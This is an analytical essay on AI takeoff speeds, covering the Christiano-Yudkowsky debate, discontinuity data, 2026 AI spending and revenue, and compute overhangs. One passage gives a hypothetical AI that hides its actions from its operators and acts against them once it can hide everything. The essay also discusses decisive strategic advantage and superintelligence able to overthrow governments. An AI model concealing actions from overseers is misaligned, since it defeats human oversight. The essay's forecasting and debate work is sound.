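# How capital requirements and lab concentration affect the possibility of a rapid AI takeoff

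## What a rapid takeoff is, and three facts about the AI industry

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to ability far beyond it. People who expect a takeoff disagree about whether it would last days or decades, and whether it would begin with a sudden leap or grow out of ordinary progress. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes both possibilities. A sudden takeoff would come with little warning. In a slow takeoff, people could test AIs that fall just short of human level and governments would have time to prepare, but competition among many actors would determine the outcome and nobody would really control it.

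Three facts about today's AI industry might affect how fast a takeoff would go. The first is the capital requirement: frontier systems, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not, cost enormous sums to build, mostly for chips, data centres and electric power. The second is concentration, since a handful of companies, the frontier labs, do nearly all of the building. The third is that the lead changes hands, and a rival may match or overtake the leading lab within a few months. Each of these facts could plausibly speed a takeoff up or slow it down, partly because people use "fast takeoff" to mean several different things.

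Even the starting point of a takeoff is vague. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Other definitions are stricter, and the choice of definition can move the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. A takeoff may therefore appear much faster or slower depending on which of these points it is measured from.

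### Where the argument comes from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that this would set off an "intelligence explosion". The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected progress to come from many contributions spread over many competing organisations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which was widely read, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took seriously the prospect that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In February 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up several of Hanson's arguments in a post called "Takeoff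 Speeds". He mainly argued that somebody will build a worse version of any powerful AI first, and that the worse version will already have changed the world a great deal. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published the same year by the small research group AI Impacts, reviewed the arguments for a sudden jump and found none that raised the chance much above the very low rate for technologies in general, though it called the question open. All of these people wrote before any company had spent a billion dollars on training a single model, which is one reason to revisit their arguments.

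### Jumps and steep climbs

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a particular advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what you would expect from its past trend. The size of the jump is the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement. In its example, the computer chess ratings kept by a Swedish association of chess-computer enthusiasts jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress.

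Jumps worth more than about ten years of progress seem to be rare on measures that people care about; AI Impacts had verified around five when it wrote. The researchers used judgement to extend each trend, so careful people could disagree about the size of a given jump. They also excluded cases where a measure first rose above zero, because every measure does that once and any gain from zero counts as infinitely many years of progress.

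AI progress can be very fast without a sudden jump. Suppose the best AI score on some test has risen by ten points a year for a decade, and consider two ways it could rise by about 40 points next year. In the first, a lab switches on a system that scores 40 points higher than anything before it, which is a discontinuity of four years. In the second, a new system comes out every month. January's adds one point, and each later system adds a fifth more than the one before it did. By December the score has again risen by about 40 points, but no single system has added more than nine months' worth of progress at the old rate. This second case is a fast continuous takeoff, and it gives people a dozen chances to notice that something is happening, while the sudden jump gives them none.

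Strictly speaking, Good's intelligence explosion is rapid but continuous growth. AI Impacts concedes that if AI helps to improve AI, each step is only a little faster than the last, even though the whole process could look much like a discontinuity to people watching. So someone can reject every argument for a jump and still expect a takeoff that lasts only months. Whether a shortage of computing power would hold back this feedback loop is a separate and large question.

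The rapid progress could come either in reaching AGI or after it. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes a "sudden emergence" of AGI from an "explosive aftermath", in which capabilities increase rapidly once AGI exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* defines the term as a leap to extremely capable systems after a run of mostly inconsequential ones. It adds that when people say "hard takeoff", it is often unclear which of the two they mean.

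Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Labs might reach human level through a long series of slightly better models, and progress might then accelerate sharply because the AI has taken over the research. Or a surprising idea might produce human-level AI almost overnight, after which progress is slow because every further gain needs another data centre. An argument about money or the number of labs may well apply to how suddenly human-level AI emerges but not to how fast progress is afterwards, or vice versa.

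### Three ways to measure the speed

Bostrom's measure, the simplest, is the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. As Daniel Kokotajlo summarises it in a note on historical precedents for AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. An AI that went from human level to superintelligence between a Monday and that Friday would count as fast. One that took eighteen months would count as moderate, though some readers may call that fast.

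Christiano instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. Output that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If growth is 3%, 5%, 10% and 30% in four successive years and then 100% in the fifth, output rises by only about 55% over the first four years, so the takeoff is fast even though growth increased every year. If growth in the first four years is 8%, 15%, 25% and 40% instead, output more than doubles before the fifth year, so the takeoff is slow.

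Kokotajlo searched the historical record for takeoffs that were fast by Christiano's test at any scale, meaning that world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled within four times that number. He found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. Estimates of output for those millennia are very rough, so it seems safe to conclude only that a fast takeoff by this test would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

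World output is also an indirect measure of what AI can do. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy with two parts, one that AI drives and one that it doesn't. AI can improve gradually for years while its part is too small to noticeably affect total output, and then total output rises abruptly. Measured by output, the takeoff is fast even though the technology developed slowly.

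Tom Davidson, in work for the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a measure that stays closer to the technology. It is the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do 100% of them. The measure tracks what AI could do because employers may take years to use what is available. If AI reached the 20% mark in January 2030 and the 100% mark that October, the takeoff would have lasted nine months, which almost anyone would call fast. Davidson's measure ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so two people could agree on every date and still report takeoffs of quite different lengths.

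A hypothetical example shows how much the results can differ. AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030 and all of them by the end of 2032. Superintelligence follows a year later. Companies are slow to adopt these systems, so world output grows at its usual pace through 2034 and then doubles in 2035. This takeoff lasts three years by Davidson's measure, is moderate in Bostrom's bands, and is fast by Christiano's test.

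### A jump in what?

When labs compete, a rapid takeoff could mean a jump in any of three things: the world frontier, which is the level of the best AI anywhere; one lab's lead over the others; or the level of the best AI that outsiders know about. One of these can jump without the others more easily than one might think.

Three imaginary labs, Aster, Birch and Cedar, have released their best systems, which score 100, 98 and 80 on a test where the top score has been rising by ten points a year. A university team then publishes a better training method. Every lab applies it within a week and gains 40 points, but keeps its new system private. The world frontier has jumped by four years of progress, while Aster still leads Birch by two points and the public has seen none of the new systems.

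In June, Aster buys Birch. No AI has improved, but Aster's lead over its nearest rival grows from two points to twenty, or two years of progress at the old rate. In September, Aster releases its best system, and the top public score rises from 100 to 140 overnight, although neither the frontier nor any lab's lead changes that day.

People worry about different kinds of jump for different reasons. A decisive strategic advantage depends on a lab's lead over the others, while how much warning governments get depends on what they can see. AI Impacts found that large jumps in the best performance on record are rare, but that gives little reason to doubt that one lab could get far ahead of the rest or withhold its best system for a year. The facts about the industry may also apply to one kind of jump and not another. For example, heavy spending could smooth progress at the world frontier without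 keeping the labs close together.

### What frontier AI costs, and who can pay

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet are the four largest operators of data centres. Their capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025, and after their first-quarter results they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Later totals for 2026 were similar. At the end of July, Morales (2026) gave $745 billion in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. On 30 October, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the companies' latest guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* and got $720 to $740 billion, made up of $220 billion for Amazon, $195 to $205 billion for Google, $135 to $145 billion for Meta and $170 billion for Microsoft. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion because outside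 suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so money was not the tightest limit for at least one company.

Most of this spending is for AI, though some would have happened without it, and the total is roughly three times what the same companies spent two years earlier, according to New York Times reporting cited in IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

Spending is less certain to keep rising than the figures for 2026 suggest. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds the software company Oracle to the four and finds that together they spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big AI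 data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. However, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, intends to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027. A plan of that size depends on investors' willingness to fund it.

Data-centre spending differs from a lab's own computing bill because the lab can rent data centres. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed its bill in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published on 26 October 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). That sum covers both training models and running them for customers, so it overstates the cost of building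 a model.

A lab has to promise far more money than it has so far spent. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $112.4 billion of cash at the end of June. Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue from April to June was $11.6 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about seventeen years of revenue, so the company can meet them only if it keeps growing very fast or keeps finding investors. Investor demand can also change quickly. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion around the time of the filing, down from roughly $2 trillion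 a week before.

The AI industry is concentrated among labs and also among the companies that supply them. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Hindustan Times notes that they and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Because a few suppliers support several labs, the number of labs only partly shows how concentrated the industry is.

Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026) puts the cost of a cutting-edge model at several billion dollars and counts five companies, none of them Chinese, that have been able to spend that much: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The essay argues that only OpenAI and Anthropic have got their money's worth and are setting the pace. Its judgment of Google looks like the weakest part of this argument. It relies on programmers' preferences in coding tools, including an informal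 survey in which under 1% of respondents preferred Google's Gemini, and the essay acknowledges that Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. The frontier in spring 2026 therefore had two labs if judged by results, or as many as five if judged by ability to spend.

The leading lab also changes over time. According to Second Thoughts, OpenAI was ahead for about three years after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, most insiders thought that Anthropic had passed it by early 2026, and the two were about level by May.

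## Whether heavy investment makes progress smoother

Christiano made the best-known case that heavy investment smooths AI progress in his 2018 post. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the post line by line, and the two then argued about it in writing. Christiano's reasoning has four steps:

1. Powerful AI would be worth an enormous amount of money.
2. Many people will therefore spend heavily on trying to build it.
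3. A slightly worse version of any powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody builds it first, and it is already nearly as useful.
4. Where many people have searched hard for years, they have found most of the small ideas with huge effects, and each further gain takes a lot of work.

If all of this holds, no single system will put the world frontier far above its earlier trend. Suppose a lab could raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. By Christiano's reasoning, someone would have had an incentive six months earlier to raise $5 billion for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because it would earn six months of extraordinary profits. The $10 billion system would then arrive in a world the earlier one had already transformed, and would be only an incremental advance.

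Even if this conclusion is right, one lab could be well ahead of the others or keep its best system private, and progress could be extremely fast. In 2021, Christiano expected that AI would at some point double the speed of the whole field of AI research. He thought the next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three.

### What investors can't see

Yudkowsky doubts that the investment would go to the approach that turns out to matter. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret", meaning something important that people could discover but hardly anybody knows yet. Yudkowsky argues that Christiano has to assume there are no such secrets on the way to powerful AI, so that everyone can see which approaches will be profitable and several rich organisations are already spending on each. He grants that some industries are like this, such as chipmaking, which advances through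 many small improvements. But he thinks a lot of technical progress has happened where there was too little investment for rivals to be working on the same things. Even if the world put a trillion dollars into AI research, the system that mattered could be an odd prototype outside the main lines of work, on which somebody spends a billion dollars before anybody else has spent a hundred million.

One of his examples is the Wright brothers. Plenty of money went into faster travel around 1903, but hardly any of it went into powered aircraft. The brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these did not fly under power at all, let alone at a fifth of its speed.

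Christiano replies that the Flyer was close to worthless. Aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered to the economy, and as engineers improved them, aviation became an ordinary industry with many competitors. He thinks few people worked on the first aeroplane because there was so little money in it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked whether the Wright brothers knew something valuable that everyone else had missed, or whether everyone knew roughly how to achieve flight and that it wouldn't make them rich. Both descriptions fit the history of flight reasonably well, so the example probably can't settle the question.

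Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether AlphaGo is evidence against the idea that heavy investment makes progress smoother. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's lab DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and Yudkowsky points out that it broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano answers that a single programmer had written much of the best earlier software, and that you should expect a jump when a large lab enters a field like that. He also estimates that the jump was only a few years of progress. Yudkowsky responds that companies were already spending billions on better software in general, but this produced no close rival to AlphaGo because no comparable team was attempting the same thing.

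The two men seem to agree that where funding is thin, the first organisation to invest heavily can make a sudden jump in progress. They disagree about whether the decisive AI will come from the heavily or thinly funded part of the field.

Spending since then has mostly matched Christiano's prediction. In 2021 he estimated that AI research spending was about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions. The four largest data-centre operators now plan more than $700 billion of capital spending in a single year, so nobody can surprise the world by being the first to invest heavily in large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. This spending protects much less against a surprise from a different kind of design, since most of it buys chips for the same broad family of systems. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who thinks AGI will need something importantly different from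 a language model, expects less than two years between when people widely know how to build such a system and when growth becomes explosive.

Christiano also attached a condition to his argument. He said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from $100 billion of AI research in total, ever, to $1 trillion in one year. So heavy spending has to build up over time if it is to smooth anything. The four companies' capital spending rose by about 77% from 2025 to 2026. That is very fast growth for an industry of this size, but it is a long way from tenfold. (Capital spending is also a poor stand-in for research, because much of it pays for serving customers.)

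Yudkowsky also doubted that an almost-powerful AI could earn much, because he thinks regulators and bureaucracies already block most modest improvements. He says scientists can design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time getting permission to sell it. In another of his examples, a company uses world-ending AI technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators approve it. Christiano thought it unlikely that every government would block factories, solar panels, robots, chips and everything else that AI might improve. Events so far favor Christiano on this point, but not decisively, because the labs have earned their money largely from software, and Yudkowsky had named coding tools as a relatively lightly regulated market.

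### Whether a slightly worse AI is slightly less useful

Christiano's argument requires that an AI with nearly all the right ingredients also has nearly all the impact. Yudkowsky calls this step invalid. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value, and which digital currency used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth of the transactions. His main example is the chimpanzee, which has at least 95% of the human brain's design but has never had close to 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

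Chimpanzees are central to this debate because they suggest that intelligence might have a missing ingredient, or "secret sauce", after which progress comes very quickly. The overview post *miri conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* reports that Christiano's answer is based on optimisation for performance. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so their lack of it is little evidence of how hard it is to develop useful intelligence gradually. AI companies do try to make their systems useful. If some ingredient made AI much more broadly capable, they would add it as early as they could, while it still worked badly, and then improve it.

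Yudkowsky thinks this explains away the only example we have. He argues that evolution turned something like a chimpanzee into a human with fairly few genetic changes, so some small design changes must bring very wide new abilities. He sees no guarantee that AI developers will find a weak version of such a change years before a strong one. Christiano asked whether graphs of AI performance would look unusual when a system reached this "core of generality". Yudkowsky asked in return whether the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, had made those graphs jump. Christiano thought it had not, but he had only one good graph in mind.

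Yudkowsky also argues that a small change in ability can produce a large change in behaviour. For example, an AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it is doing does nothing, because they would catch it. A slightly better AI that can hide everything goes ahead. Ability has improved smoothly, but people see a sudden change. This seems right, and heavy investment wouldn't prevent it. However, this is a jump in what the public and the operators see, whereas Christiano's argument is about the frontier.

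His other threshold comes from nuclear physics. The growth of a chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If that factor is 0.999, one unit of neutrons shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of a unit after ten thousand generations. If it is 1.001, one unit grows to about 22,000. Yudkowsky thinks that AI which improves AI could behave in the same way, so he is unmoved by Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement, since the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour.

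But crossing a threshold wouldn't necessarily look sudden, because the length of that stage depends on how long one generation takes. A neutron generation in a reactor lasts a small fraction of a second. If a round of AI research takes a month, growth by a factor of 1.001 per round takes about 58 years to produce a doubling. Self-improving AI could have a much larger factor or much shorter rounds, and then Yudkowsky would be right about the speed.

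Christiano does think a hard takeoff would be very likely in one case: if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. The labs don't appear to be holding back in this way now. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), automating AI research is a major goal for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

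### How lumpy innovation is

Innovation is lumpy if a few big discoveries account for most of the progress, and smooth if many small ones do. Hanson thinks most of the value of innovation in general comes from small improvements. He has also argued that citations of research papers are distributed similarly in most fields, with many papers getting little attention and a few getting a great deal, and he sees no reason to expect AI to be much lumpier than other fields.

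An Astral Codex Ten post illustrates Hanson's view with the Industrial Revolution. Inventors went from gears to steam engines to railways over many decades, each invention helped people make others, and the world changed completely without any single moment of industrialisation. The post considers Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008, because he expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains in software, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. But his claim about lumpiness doesn't depend on brain copying. His evidence from citations is weaker, because citations count how many researchers found a paper useful and don't measure how much it improved performance. Even an ordinary field also occasionally produces a hugely important paper.

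AI Impacts searched for very large jumps in technological progress, and by 2020 its researchers had covered 37 trends, including building height, ship size and explosive power. For each trend, they collected the record values over time and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. They found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. Because they looked for trends likely to contain large jumps, technology as a whole is probably smoother than these trends.

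The ten events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, a long-range German gun from the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. AI Impacts did not sort them by funding, so any pattern is a matter of judgement, but most were clearly expensive. At first sight, this is evidence against the idea that money makes progress smooth.

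Christiano's argument, however, depends on how much rivals had already been spending, rather than on how much the winning project cost. Nobody had been building ships slightly smaller than the *Great Eastern*. The record jumped because its backers paid all at once for a ship several times larger than anything afloat. The pyramid and the bridge are similar. A measure of size can always jump if somebody spends far more than anyone has before, but that is much harder to do where many competitors are already spending close to what they can afford.

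The superconductor is a harder case for Christiano's view. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is very cold. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had been about 23 degrees above absolute zero since 1973. It rose to about 35 degrees in 1986, and early in 1987 a small group of university researchers reached about 93 degrees with a ceramic that many laboratories could have made. Physicists and companies had wanted such a material for decades, so this looks like a valuable secret that investors had missed. Christiano's answer about the Wright Flyer also applies here, since the material was brittle and took many years of further work to become useful.

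### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is a stronger counterexample to the idea that heavy investment makes progress smoother, because it was both very well funded and immediately important. The United States spent about $2 billion on it during the Second World War. Earlier explosives had improved slowly. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, more than three thousand times its own weight. AI Impacts estimated that this jump in power per unit of weight equalled around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. It did not find a clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on cost was weak.

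Several steps of Christiano's argument failed for the atomic bomb. The bomb was valuable and a government did spend heavily on it, but nobody could build a slightly worse version to use or sell first, because a piece of uranium well below the critical mass doesn't explode. Almost all of the spending was also by one project, which worked in secret and finished less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission, so a competitive industry had no time to develop and explore the ideas.

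Frontier AI labs sell imperfect versions of their systems to millions of customers, and several labs compete. These seem like good reasons to expect smoother progress. They would be much weaker if a government took over the leading labs and ran them in secret, or if the most important step in AI turned out to have a threshold beyond which capabilities jumped suddenly.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah bases his forecast on the history of other technologies. If one technology in twenty has a sudden, huge impact, he starts with a chance of about 5% for AI and changes it only if he learns something special about AI. Bensinger thinks most other technologies are the wrong comparison. You don't estimate the chance that a bookshop has a certain book from the fact that most shops don't sell books, and general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in the form of humans. For Shah, the answer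 depends mainly on whether AGI would be a new sort of thing, as the atomic bomb was, or a larger and better version of today's neural networks. If it is the latter, he sees nothing that should move him far from 5%. Bensinger's analogy is a fair warning against relying on technologies that have little in common with AI, but it doesn't provide a probability, and the human example is limited because evolution was not a competitive industry.

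### The revenue test

In 2023 Christiano suggested a way to judge the dispute before it is settled. If he is right, AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before world output starts doubling every year. If takeoff is fast, AI will earn less than that beforehand, but people who expect a fast takeoff rarely say how much less. For that case he offered a range from $10 million a year, for "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each of the six tenfold increases gets a sixth of it.

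Now suppose that yearly revenue reaches $100 billion and no takeoff has begun. Four of the six factors of ten have been passed. On the fast view, there was only a one in three chance of getting this far without a takeoff, while on the slow view it was practically certain. The odds therefore shift by a factor of three in favour of a slow takeoff, so even odds would become three to one, or 75%.

Revenue is now at about that level. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion from April to June, an annual rate of $46 billion. Later figures are higher. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) gives the company's rate at the end of July, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) gives a figure for OpenAI. Together they come to about $135 billion. Both figures are unaudited, come from unnamed sources, and project recent sales over a full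 year, so neither company had earned that much in twelve months. Anthropic's annualized quarter and the $40 billion that the press reported for OpenAI in August add up to about $86 billion, also unaudited. The choice of total makes very little difference on a logarithmic scale, since the lower one gives an update of 2.9 and the higher one 3.2. Neither total includes what Google and others earn from AI.

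The starting range is a bigger problem than the accounts. Byrnes objected that his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about what ordinary AI software will earn, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He also thought it had long been obvious that such software could earn more than $1 billion a year, since people already used machine translation in the 1990s and the translation industry is worth about $60 billion. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must at least think that earlier systems won't transform the world first. Some level of revenue must therefore count against the view, and he asked why $1 trillion should be possible and $10 trillion impossible.

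Both have a point, and the size of the update depends on the range. If the range starts at $1 billion, it covers four factors of ten, and revenue of $100 billion has passed two of them, so the update is twofold. If the fast view puts all of its probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the same revenue is no evidence against it. Byrnes is surely right that $10 million was never a serious ceiling, so a roughly twofold update seems easier to defend than a threefold one. Until a takeoff happens, the test can only count against the fast view, as Christiano admits.

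His guess about the rate of growth was less accurate. In 2021 he guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Five doublings would turn $10 million into $320 million, and Anthropic alone took in about 36 times that in one quarter of 2026. Not all of that was for coding, but AI sales have clearly grown far faster than he guessed.

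### The size of steps on an index

Revenue is only an indirect measure of an AI system's ability. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. The research organisation Epoch AI has since offered one answer, its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score.

The clearest candidate for a jump on this index came in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview raised the best score from 130.0 to 136.6. It was the first "reasoning model", trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Over the previous eighteen months, the best score had risen by 4.2 points, from GPT-4's 125.8 in March 2023, or 2.8 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 6.6 points equals about 2.4 years of progress.

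The answer depends on where the earlier trend starts, because progress was slow in the year after GPT-4. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds growth of about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90% faster than before, which implies about 8 points a year over the whole earlier period. At that rate, the step equals ten months of progress. One of the most important changes of method in recent AI therefore brought between about ten months and two and a half years of progress at once. This is a real step, but it is far below the ten years that AI Impacts treats as rare, and well within what Christiano's argument allows. Overall progress also sped up at about the same time. At 15 points a year, the labs now make the same gain in a little over five months without a new kind of model.

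Scores on a single test can rise much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier system scored 0.5%. Another scored 30% in July, and a third scored 63% in September under the foundation's standard conditions. The third system scored 99.9% the same day when it used extra OpenAI-designed software to manage its memory. The March score was so close to zero that converting the rise since then into years of earlier progress would be meaningless.

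Much of this abruptness comes from how people design tests. Mowshowitz, who blogs as Zvi, observes that scores on a fixed test usually follow an S-shaped curve, because the hard questions are seldom much harder than the easy ones. Suppose ability rises by ten points every year and each question on a test requires an ability between 150 and 155. The score will stay at zero for years and then rise to 100% within six months. An index that combines easy and hard tests hides these jumps, which is desirable when measuring the frontier as a whole.

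But progress on some individual tasks may look more like progress on ARC-AGI-3. Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, while Yudkowsky expected sharp, jagged advances. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 fits Yudkowsky's prediction better. If automating AI research is a similar task, the index's smooth trend is less reassuring about the risk of a rapid takeoff than it appears.

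### Christiano's views in late 2026

Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026, in three public lectures in Toronto and a long interview. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's central estimate as a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. In Patel's earlier interview, also titled *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. The earlier and later odds may not refer to exactly the same level of AI, but the change is very large.

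His main reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. He says the evidence is consistent with the pace of progress having roughly doubled in the past six to twelve months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power. Part of this evidence comes from Anthropic and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's report appears to be the one that The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026) lists as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz calls it the result you would have expected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), since Anthropic's private data matched the public trend and what lab employees had been saying.

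Christiano's other reason comes from mathematics, where AI produced a surge of results in October 2026. According to BetaKit, he thinks these results surpassed the previous decade of progress. He asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge. He thinks machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but also gets much more attention and investment.

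If he is right about October, mathematics has just made about ten years of progress in a very short time, whether as a jump or a fast climb. This fits his old account of AlphaGo fairly well, because companies with huge budgets had applied their systems to a field that spends very little. A similar gain in machine learning would be more surprising, because the same companies have been spending there all along. Yet he now cites heavy investment as a reason why machine learning might see similar gains, whereas in 2018 he cited it as a reason to expect no jump. The two uses are compatible, since money can both speed up progress and divide it into smaller steps, but his emphasis has changed.

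Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's account is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have given in 2016. That seems right about the mechanism. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the danger comes from AI gradually taking over AI research and from training methods that the labs already use. He says that his most obvious mistake was to expect slower progress. He also told Patel that there is very little chance of getting through the transition "in a way that looks smooth", but he meant that lots of things would go wrong for society, which is compatible with continuous progress in AI.

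The dates matter to the original argument, however. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would still hold if everything happened in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that if this meant truly world-changing technology, some important assumptions would have failed and he wouldn't have much confidence in the prediction. He had assumed there would first be trillions of dollars of investment and years of widespread use. The investment has arrived sooner than most people expected, but there has been little time for widespread use.

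Under Christiano's 2018 definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2027 and output doubles during 2028. For output to have doubled over the previous four years, 2024 to 2027, it would have to grow by 83% in 2027 alone, because growth of 3% a year would have raised it by only about 9% in the first three. That won't happen, so the takeoff would count as fast. AI revenue would probably also still be far below the tens of trillions of dollars that Christiano expected beforehand. He could still be right if factories and regulators hold the economy back until the 2030s, which would leave time for a four-year doubling. Otherwise, in the one case in three that now worries him most, the takeoff would be fast by his definition even if AI improved without any jump, as he has always argued it would.

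## Whether a sudden rise in computing power could cause a jump

Christiano's case for smooth progress depends on spending that builds up over years. Computing power could still rise suddenly, because the chips may already exist and be doing something else. AI researchers call unused room for progress an overhang, which could arise in several ways. A government or a merger could pool the chips of several labs. A lab could move its chips from serving customers to research. Labs could stop training new systems for a year while factories keep making chips, then resume. Or somebody could discover a much better method when millions of suitable chips are already running.

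### How many years a sudden increase is worth

The computing power in the largest training run, the process that produces a new AI system, normally grows by some factor g each year. If somebody suddenly multiplies it by k, the increase is worth as many years as ordinary growth would have needed to produce it. Ordinary growth multiplies computing power by g^t over t years, so we need the t for which g^t equals k:

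t = ln(k) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates this growth at four to five times a year for the leading language models, though it has little data on closed models since early 2025. With g = 5, doubling the computing power of a training run equals 0.43 years of growth, or about five months, and a tenfold increase equals 1.4 years. A jump of ten years, the size that AI Impacts found to be rare, would take an increase of 5^10, or nearly ten million-fold, because computing power already grows so fast in an ordinary year.

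The formula assumes that AI's abilities keep following the trend in computing power, so a system trained with ten times the usual amount should be about as good as the system expected 1.4 years later. The formula somewhat overstates the jump because it leaves out software progress. Davidson (2023) estimated in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* that AI software was doubling in efficiency roughly every year. Combined with fivefold growth in computing power, that makes tenfold growth a year, so ten times as many chips would equal only one year of overall progress.

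### Chips that a lab already has

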